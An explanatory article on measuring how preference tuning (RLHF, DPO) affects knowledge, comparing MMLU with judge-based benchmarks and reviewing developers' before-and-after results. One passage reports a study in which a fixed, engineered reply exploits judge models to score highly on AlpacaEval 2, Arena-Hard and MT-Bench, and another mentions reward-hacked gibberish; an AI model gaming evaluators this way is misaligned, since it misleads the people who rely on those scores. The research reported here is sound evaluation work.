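# Measuring the capability cost of preference tuning with MMLU and preference benchmarks

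## Preference tuning, preference benchmarks and MMLU

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people (or a model acting as judge) prefer, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. They usually evaluate the result on a preference benchmark, which scores answers using the same sort of judgement. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each question has one correct option, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

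Researchers run MMLU on a model before and after preference tuning to see whether, as a side effect, the model can no longer show knowledge it could show before. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing what the training optimises and how each kind of test scores answers.

### From a pretrained model to a preference-tuned one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a vast body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that the model learns general language patterns and world knowledge in this phase. The resulting model is good at continuing text but often poor at doing what a user asks.

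Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The training method is much the same, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to answer them. Preference tuning normally starts from the checkpoint saved at the end of this stage.

The older route from there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut. Developers sample two answers from the SFT model for each prompt $x$, and labellers choose between them. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, learns to give each answer a single number, by minimising

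$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected pairs and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when the first answer's reward is higher by 2.

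The language model then trains against this reward:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model in training, and it is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already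 used a penalty of this form.

How much $\beta$ matters is easiest to see in the exact solution of this problem, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The ideal tuned model is the starting checkpoint with every answer reweighted by its reward. Take two answers that the starting checkpoint finds equally likely, and let their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned model favours the better one by about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A small $\beta$ therefore permits a large departure for a modest gain in reward.

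Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output. Srivastava and Aggarwal add that without it a model can degenerate into gibberish that happens to score well. The penalty was not designed to protect knowledge, and it averages the divergence over the training prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If those prompts contain no organic chemistry, a change in how the model handles organic chemistry adds nothing to the penalty directly.

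Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. Putting it into the reward-model loss produces a loss on the language model itself. Write $h(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if the model in training finds the answer more probable than the starting checkpoint does:

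$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The other symbols keep their meaning, and $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average over collected pairs, here a fixed set of prompts with their preferred and rejected answers. DPO uses no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), classic RLHF has to hold four models in memory at once, while DPO has to hold two.

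At the first step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training moves the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and that of the rejected answer to −3, a gap of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.474. With $\beta = 0.01$ it falls only to 0.668, and the model has to move much further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ before the loss flattens out. So $\beta$ plays the same role as in RLHF, although DPO has no explicit penalty term. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to text that appears in neither answer.

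### How a preference benchmark produces a score

A preference benchmark needs a fixed set of prompts, a judge, and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a score. Papers on preference tuning often use three such benchmarks, and their scoring rules differ enough that a point on one can't be converted to a fixed number of points on another.

MT-Bench has the simplest scoring rule: the score is the mean of marks out of 10 given by GPT-4. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and humanities. Each question has a follow-up, such as an instruction to rewrite the first answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks both replies, which gives 160 marks in total. The argument for using a model as judge is that it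 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of pairwise verdicts, and the experts matched one another on 81%.

AlpacaEval 2 compares answers instead of marking them singly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and so does a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo sees both answers to an instruction and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage:

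$$\mathrm{winrate}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big],$$

with $z_m$ and $z_b$ the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ the judge's probability. A model that ties with the baseline scores 50%.

The raw win rate favors longer answers. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible and compared those answers with its ordinary ones; its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and how much the two answers differ in length. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as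 long as the baseline's. After the correction, the win rate was 51.6% with the detailed prompt and 41.9% with the concise one. The correction also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to one model that follows length instructions, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

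Arena-Hard (or Arena-Hard-Auto) uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and kept 500. A judge model first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline, such as an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each tested model receives 1,000 judgments. The order is swapped because judges favour answers in certain positions. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of nearly equivalent answers, it returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

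A Bradley–Terry model then converts the judgments into a win rate against the baseline. Li and colleagues estimate a confidence interval for the win rate by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on many random resamples of the judgments. Among 20 leading models, the 95% intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. This matters when comparing two checkpoints of one model, which tend to have similar scores.

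### What MMLU contains and how it is marked

An MMLU score, unlike any of these, is a count of correct answers. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect questions by hand from freely available sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has at least 100 test questions, for a total of 14,079 by the paper's count. Another five questions per subject serve as worked examples, which testers usually place in the prompt before the test question.

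Every question has four options. A made-up one of the same type, for high school physics:

> A rigid, sealed container holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. A heater raises the temperature to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure?
>
> (A) It falls by half.
> (B) It stays the same.
> (C) It doubles.
> (D) It increases fourfold.
>
> Answer:

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Because of this floor, a fall in the score understates how much a model has lost. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, for a score of 70%. If it loses the ability to answer another four questions in every hundred, its score falls by only three points, because it guesses one of the four correctly on average. A model that starts near 25% has little room to fall. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues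 tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the largest scored 43.9%. They estimate expert-level accuracy at roughly 90%.

There are two main ways to mark an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues used log-probability scoring: they read off the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D directly after "Answer:", and took the highest as its choice. The model writes nothing. Some testing software instead scores the full text of each option. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a mathematics test with three options per question, gives the usual formula. For an option $y$ of $\ell$ tokens after a prompt $x$, the score is

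$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}),$$

where dividing by $\ell$ stops long options from losing merely because they are long.

The alternative is to let the model generate an answer and then look for a letter in it. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) adopted this method because many companies sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities.

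The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. For example, after the physics question a model might give 31% to C, 19% to the other three letters together, and 40% to the word "The", as the opening of "The pressure doubles". Log-probability scoring counts the question as correct, but a program that expects the reply to begin with a letter counts it as wrong. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows how much the choice of method can matter, with one 65-billion-parameter model scoring 63.6% or 48.8% on MMLU depending on the testing code.

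### Capability cost

The capability cost of preference tuning is the fall in performance on a task, relative to the starting checkpoint, that the tuning causes. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write it as a subtraction,

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta),$$

where $C$ is a model's average score over a set of capability benchmarks. With MMLU as the only benchmark, a model that scores 65.0% before tuning and 63.8% after it shows a measured cost of 1.2 percentage points; a negative value would be a gain. The literature also calls this the alignment tax, a phrase for which Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

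Measuring the capability cost of preference tuning requires the score of the same model before tuning. Public leaderboards compare whichever models happen to be listed, which does not measure that cost. For example, Zheng and colleagues report scores for two models built on Meta's LLaMA family. Alpaca-13B has 48.1% on MMLU and 4.53 on MT-Bench, while the fully trained version of Vicuna-7B has 47.1% and 6.00. Vicuna-7B is one point lower on MMLU, but it has about half as many parameters, and it gained 11.9 points over the model it was trained from, LLaMA-7B, which scored 35.2%. Both models were trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the difference between them cannot be a cost of preference tuning. Unrelated models differ in size, pretraining text and fine-tuning data, and any of these can change MMLU scores by more than preference tuning does.

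The same figures show that using the pretrained model as the baseline can hide a loss from preference tuning. If preference tuning had lowered this Vicuna's MMLU score by two points, the model would still have scored almost ten points higher than the pretrained LLaMA-7B. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the alignment tax relative to the SFT model.

There is reason to expect a model to lose some capability in preference tuning, because training rewards preferred answers to the training prompts, and only the pull towards the starting checkpoint protects the model's knowledge of unrelated matters. If that pull is weak or training is long, parameters that also carry this knowledge can change without affecting the loss.

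## Do preference scores already show lost knowledge?

If preference tuning made a model forget some chemistry, its answers about chemistry would get worse, and a good judge would mark them down. The preference score would then show the loss, and running MMLU as well would add little. This depends on how heavily judges penalise factual errors and how many prompts test the lost knowledge. Most of the evidence suggests that the penalty is weak and that few prompts test the lost knowledge. Preference rankings correlate with MMLU across models, sometimes strongly, but much of that correlation comes from comparing models of very different strength.

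### Equal preference scores, unequal knowledge

The paper that introduced MT-Bench already contained a clear example. Zheng and colleagues scored ten models on MMLU and MT-Bench, and eight of them on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The ten included Vicuna models, which are LLaMA models fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna came in three versions, each trained on a different amount of this text.

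| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.74 | 35.2 | 0.22 | none |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0 | 0.26 | none |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.54 | 40.1 | 0.26 | 4.4 million |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 48.1 | 0.30 | 4.4 million |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 5.95 | 37.3 | 0.32 | 4.8 million |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 6.04 | 44.1 | 0.30 | 184 million |
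| Vicuna-7B (all) | 6.00 | 47.1 | 0.32 | 370 million |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 6.39 | 52.1 | 0.35 | 370 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 | – | – |

Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 but its MMLU score by only 2.1 points, to 37.3%. A version trained on 77 times as much text scored 47.1% on MMLU but only 0.05 higher on MT-Bench, a difference too small to mean anything on a test with so few questions. MT-Bench is therefore unlikely to reveal a two-point loss on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model the style GPT-4 prefers, and they recommended using both kinds of benchmark.

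In that example, knowledge rose while the preference score did not change. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where knowledge fell. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of text, largely ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. On MMLU, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from. On Natural Questions, a factual question test, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

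The imitations copied the form of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 classified 98% of that imitation's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of LLaMA's. One answer, about two reinforcement-learning algorithms, had the same overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's answer, but was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant training could easily miss that. Gudibande and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and its judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

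Training on more shared ChatGPT conversations raised MMLU scores in the Vicuna experiment but not in the imitation experiment, although both started from LLaMA and used conversations from the same website. The experiments differed in the amount of data and in training settings, and nobody has isolated which difference explains the results. In both, preference ratings barely moved as the fine-tuning data grew. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are evidence about what raters notice, but they don't show how preference tuning affects capability.

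### What judges reward

A more direct test is to change one property of an answer and have the judge score it again. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues did this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), using Arena-Hard answers from a strong 8-billion-parameter model. Changing one important fact in every answer, for instance "always" to "never", lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers sarcastically lowered it by 96%. Compressing them lowered it by 63%, even though the judge had instructions to treat conciseness as a virtue and not to favour long answers.

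The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer and the planted error only one, and because Feuer and colleagues did not ask people to rate the edited answers. The 13% figure still gives a rough estimate of how a fall in MMLU would affect the Arena-Hard score. A two-point fall on MMLU means a net two more wrong answers per hundred questions. If an error in every answer lowers the Arena-Hard score by 13%, an error in 2% of answers should lower it by about 0.3%, assuming the penalty scales in proportion. For a model with a score of 40, that is about a tenth of a point, while the 95% confidence interval on an Arena-Hard score can be as wide as four points.

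A reply can score highly without answering the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same useless reply to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified entry from a real model had 57.5%. Similar replies reached 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. These replies were deliberately engineered to exploit the judge, and fixed replies that only praised themselves had win rates below 1%. Ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce such a text, so the result sets an outer limit on how misleading scores can be but doesn't estimate how misleading they usually are.

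The judges in these experiments were mostly versions of GPT-4, long since superseded, but newer judges still differ from people on style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human annotators compared 30 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type). The annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, and four of the five judge models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, though the sample was small. The gap was larger in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where people and judge models compared short stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. People favoured the reasoning models in 58% of their votes, while five judge set-ups favoured them in 87% to 99% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The judges' preference was partly associated with surface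 style.

*CHARM* (2025) documents the bias most relevant to preference tuning. The reward models it tested gave some language models far higher scores than their standing among human voters on Chatbot Arena would justify, sometimes above much stronger models. The overrated models had all been through preference optimisation, including a version of Google's Gemma 2 tuned with SimPO, a relative of DPO. If judge models share this bias, part of the gain on a preference benchmark after tuning comes from the bias and could hide a loss elsewhere.

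A judge model can have such biases even if its average agreement with people is high. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three recent judge models agreed with human choices about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. The models may share preferences that people don't have, although noise in the human choices would produce the same pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) advises against choosing a judge solely by its agreement with people.

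### Why rankings still correlate with MMLU

Models that know more tend to rank higher with voters. *Project MPG* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between Chatbot Arena scores and MMLU scores, and 0.85 between the ranks. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, had 2,104 people compare four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on more than 13,000 single-turn prompts and longer conversations. They also ran the four Llama models on 160 benchmarks. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and several MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors.

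Other samples give weaker correlations. Across nine models in *Auto-Arena* (2024), the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.56 for MMLU, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between Chatbot Arena and HELM, a suite of tests with known answers, and 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM. They claim in their abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with knowledge, which is more than these figures support. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

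Part of the mismatch comes from subject matter. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) selected questions with known answers from existing tests, including MMLU, to match the topics people ask about on the web. Scores on these mixtures correlated with Chatbot Arena at 0.93 and 0.96, so right-or-wrong questions can closely reproduce a preference ranking when they cover the same topics. But if a preference benchmark's prompts seldom cover a subject, a model can lose knowledge of that subject without any judge seeing a worse answer. Ni and colleagues found that Arena-Hard's 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical topics, while MMLU also covers law, history and medicine.

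The choice of models matters at least as much. Across the ten models tabulated above, the correlation between MMLU and MT-Bench is 0.78. It drops to 0.33 without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because those two models score far above the rest on both tests.

A simple model explains the drop. Suppose that a preference score $P$ is the sum of the MMLU score $M$ and a contribution $S$ from everything else that judges reward, such as tone and formatting, and that $M$ and $S$ vary independently from model to model. The correlation between $P$ and $M$ is then

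$$r = \frac{\sigma_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_S^2}},$$

where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of $M$ and $S$ across the models in the sample. Let $\sigma_S$ be 8 points. In a sample that ranges from weak models to the best available, $\sigma_M$ might be 15 points, which gives $r = 0.88$. Among models of similar strength it might be 2 points, and $r$ is 0.24. The link between knowledge and preference is identical in the two samples.

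Suppose tuning one model lowers $M$ by 2 points and raises $S$ by 10. Its preference score rises by 8, and someone who knew only that the two measures correlate at 0.88 would infer that its knowledge had improved. The example even exaggerates how strongly preference scores reflect lost knowledge, since each lost MMLU point lowers the preference score by a full point. Between the smallest and largest Vicuna-7B training sets, a 9.8-point difference in MMLU corresponded to a difference of only 0.05 on MT-Bench.

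The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is an extreme case of comparing models across a wide range of sizes. Its four models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and went through the same stages of training, so they differ mainly in size. Almost any two scores that improve with size will therefore correlate. With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the small sample may limit how far their predictions generalise. The problem persists in larger collections. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined 133 benchmarks and attributed some near-perfect correlations between unrelated benchmarks to the particular few models that had scores on both.

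Judges are also least reliable when two models are close in quality, which is when a before-and-after comparison most depends on them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts agreed on nearly 100% of non-tied comparisons when one model was much better than the other, and on about 70% when the two were close. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared judge-based rankings of more recent models with Chatbot Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48. This means that the two rankings put about 74% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

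### From correlation to cause

Larger models usually know more and write better, so preference and MMLU scores can rise together across models even if judges never check facts. A weak correlation between the scores also doesn't show that preference tuning damages knowledge. If one developer focused on pretraining and another on chat style, their models could rank differently on the two tests even if neither had lost any knowledge.

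Comparing a model with its own starting checkpoint avoids this problem. Feuer and colleagues made three such comparisons with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests they assembled to check judge preferences against known answers. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different supervised dataset, and applied DPO to all three with the same preference data, UltraFeedback. Average scores on the world-knowledge tests fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points, with a 95% margin of ±0.5 points on each score. Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points. Instruction following improved in two models and safety in all three, mostly by small amounts.

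Here the preference score and the knowledge score moved in opposite directions within one model, which a correlation across models could not have shown. The evidence is still narrow because it covers only one model size and one preference dataset. Four of the five tuning methods that Feuer and colleagues tried on one of these models lowered its knowledge score by 1.1 to 1.9 points, while the fifth, ORPO, raised it by 0.4. Their "world knowledge" score is also broader than its name suggests. Slightly more than half of its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and most of the rest test reasoning, mathematics and science. A fall of one or two points could therefore come from worse reasoning as well as forgotten facts.

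## What developers measured before and after preference tuning

Developers can easily compare a model with its own starting checkpoint because they have both. In 2022, OpenAI published such a comparison. It found large losses on several language tasks and removed most of them by changing the training. Later reports on large models mostly show little change, or gains. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because several use the pretrained model as the baseline, which can hide a loss from preference tuning.

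### InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with SFT and then RLHF, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the first version of this training made the model worse than GPT-3 on four public tests. SQuAD and DROP test answering questions about a passage in the prompt, HellaSwag tests choosing the continuation that fits a short description, and the fourth tests translation from French to English. MMLU was not among the tests, so the reported losses concern reading, common sense and translation more than recall of facts.

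The scores for the 175-billion-parameter models are F1 on SQuAD and DROP, accuracy on HellaSwag, and BLEU on translation. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU is another measure of overlap.

| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
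| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI's researchers measured losses relative to GPT-3, so their figures combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning. Comparing the final model with the SFT model separates the two. Without examples in the prompt, SQuAD scores fell by 20.6 points, 14.0 of them after SFT. Translation scores fell by 14.8 points, 12.7 of them after SFT. On DROP without examples, however, SFT had already caused most of the fall. Preference tuning made little difference on HellaSwag, where scores fell by 1.0 point without examples and rose by 1.8 with them.

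Even this subtraction is approximate. The SFT models in the table were trained on the demonstration data for 16 epochs, but RLHF started from separate models trained on it for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The table has no scores for the starting models, so the exact capability cost is unknown.

The SQuAD test had 11,873 questions, so the loss is much too large to be due to chance in which questions were included. It could partly reflect a change to a wordier style. A correct nine-word answer that contains the three-word reference answer gets an F1 of only 50 under simple word overlap. But SQuAD still fell by 14 points when the prompt included worked examples, which show the model how short an answer should be, so wordiness is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

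Some scores rose. On RTE, where the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy with no examples in the prompt rose from 57.0% after SFT to 70.4% after RLHF, although the test has only 277 questions.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

The last column of the table shows OpenAI's remedy. During RLHF, the researchers also trained the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, the model now maximises

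$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the collection it comes from, and $\gamma$ sets how much the new term counts. The first two terms depend only on how the model answers customers' prompts. The third penalises the model for getting worse at predicting text on any subject in the pretraining data.

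A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its default, and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3, which did better than the SFT model on these tests. Recovery was still incomplete, as one would expect of a penalty that covers only the training prompts, and the reward fell sharply. With $\beta$ back at an ordinary value, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more was enough to undo the losses at that size.

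The researchers chose $\gamma$ based on results from SQuAD and DROP, so good results on those two tests partly reflect that choice. HellaSwag and translation are better checks. On HellaSwag, the model trained with pretraining text beat GPT-3, and on translation without examples, it regained 10.1 of the 12.7 points lost after SFT. Labellers' preferences hardly changed. In the setting OpenAI used, the extra text doubled the training time. Another remedy, averaging the tuned model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint, avoids this extra training time.

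One reason OpenAI gave for keeping capability losses small was that people are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes models worse at tasks they care about. It also pointed out that the whole fine-tuning procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which limits how much the model can newly learn from it, though this was evidently still enough training to harm the model's capabilities.

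### Small models lost more

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar comparison at several model sizes. They averaged scores on MMLU and six other tests, which covered story completion, common sense, science questions and trivia. After RLHF, the small models did much worse on average. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did.

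These changes are relative to the raw pretrained models, so they include any gain from the training that came before RLHF. At Anthropic, that training was "context distillation" rather than an ordinary SFT stage. Bai and colleagues trained the models to behave as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always in front of them.

When a prompt contains only a question, a raw language model may not respond with an answer. Worked examples make the task clear, and RLHF no longer had an advantage when the prompt included them. The simplest reading is that RLHF made the large models better at using their knowledge to answer questions without examples, but left the knowledge itself about the same.

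A programming experiment by Bai and colleagues supports this. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and applied RLHF with data that contained almost no programming. Small models got worse at HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, and large ones improved. The baseline was the code model itself, so the difference is closer to the effect of RLHF alone. But the 52-billion-parameter code model already had the ability before RLHF, since giving it a prompt with a couple of coding examples worked slightly better than RLHF did.

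TriviaQA was the only one of the seven tests on which even the larger models did not improve. It asks for facts without offering answer choices, so it depends on recall more directly than the other tests. One test is weak evidence that the models lost knowledge, but the seven-test average could easily hide such a loss.

Bai and colleagues suggest that large models gain because they are less prone to forgetting when trained on something new. They are cautious about the role of size, though, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so suited those models best, and because the multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, tended to help large models and hurt small ones. If Anthropic's small models scored near chance on MMLU, as the smaller versions of GPT-3 did, the fall in their average score must have come mostly from other tests.

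The small models in Anthropic's 2022 experiments may have been far less capable than models of the same size today. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, released in 2023, scored 47.0% on MMLU, while the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

OpenAI saw losses in its largest model and Anthropic didn't, but the strength of the KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic set the coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's default, so if anything its models could move further from the model they started from. The two developers used different tests, data and training settings, any of which could account for the disagreement.

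In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow. They started reinforcement learning from Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, steered by a hand-written prompt. The fair baseline for Sparrow is therefore Chinchilla with that prompt. Sparrow can also search the web, and when it gave evidence for an answer to a factual question, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Search can hide a loss of knowledge, so the model's knowledge has to be tested with search switched off, both before and after tuning.

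### GPT-4: the same exam average, worse calibration

OpenAI compared the pretrained GPT-4 model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% for the pretrained model and 74.0% for the RLHF model. At this scale, post-training (everything done after pretraining) barely changed average exam accuracy.

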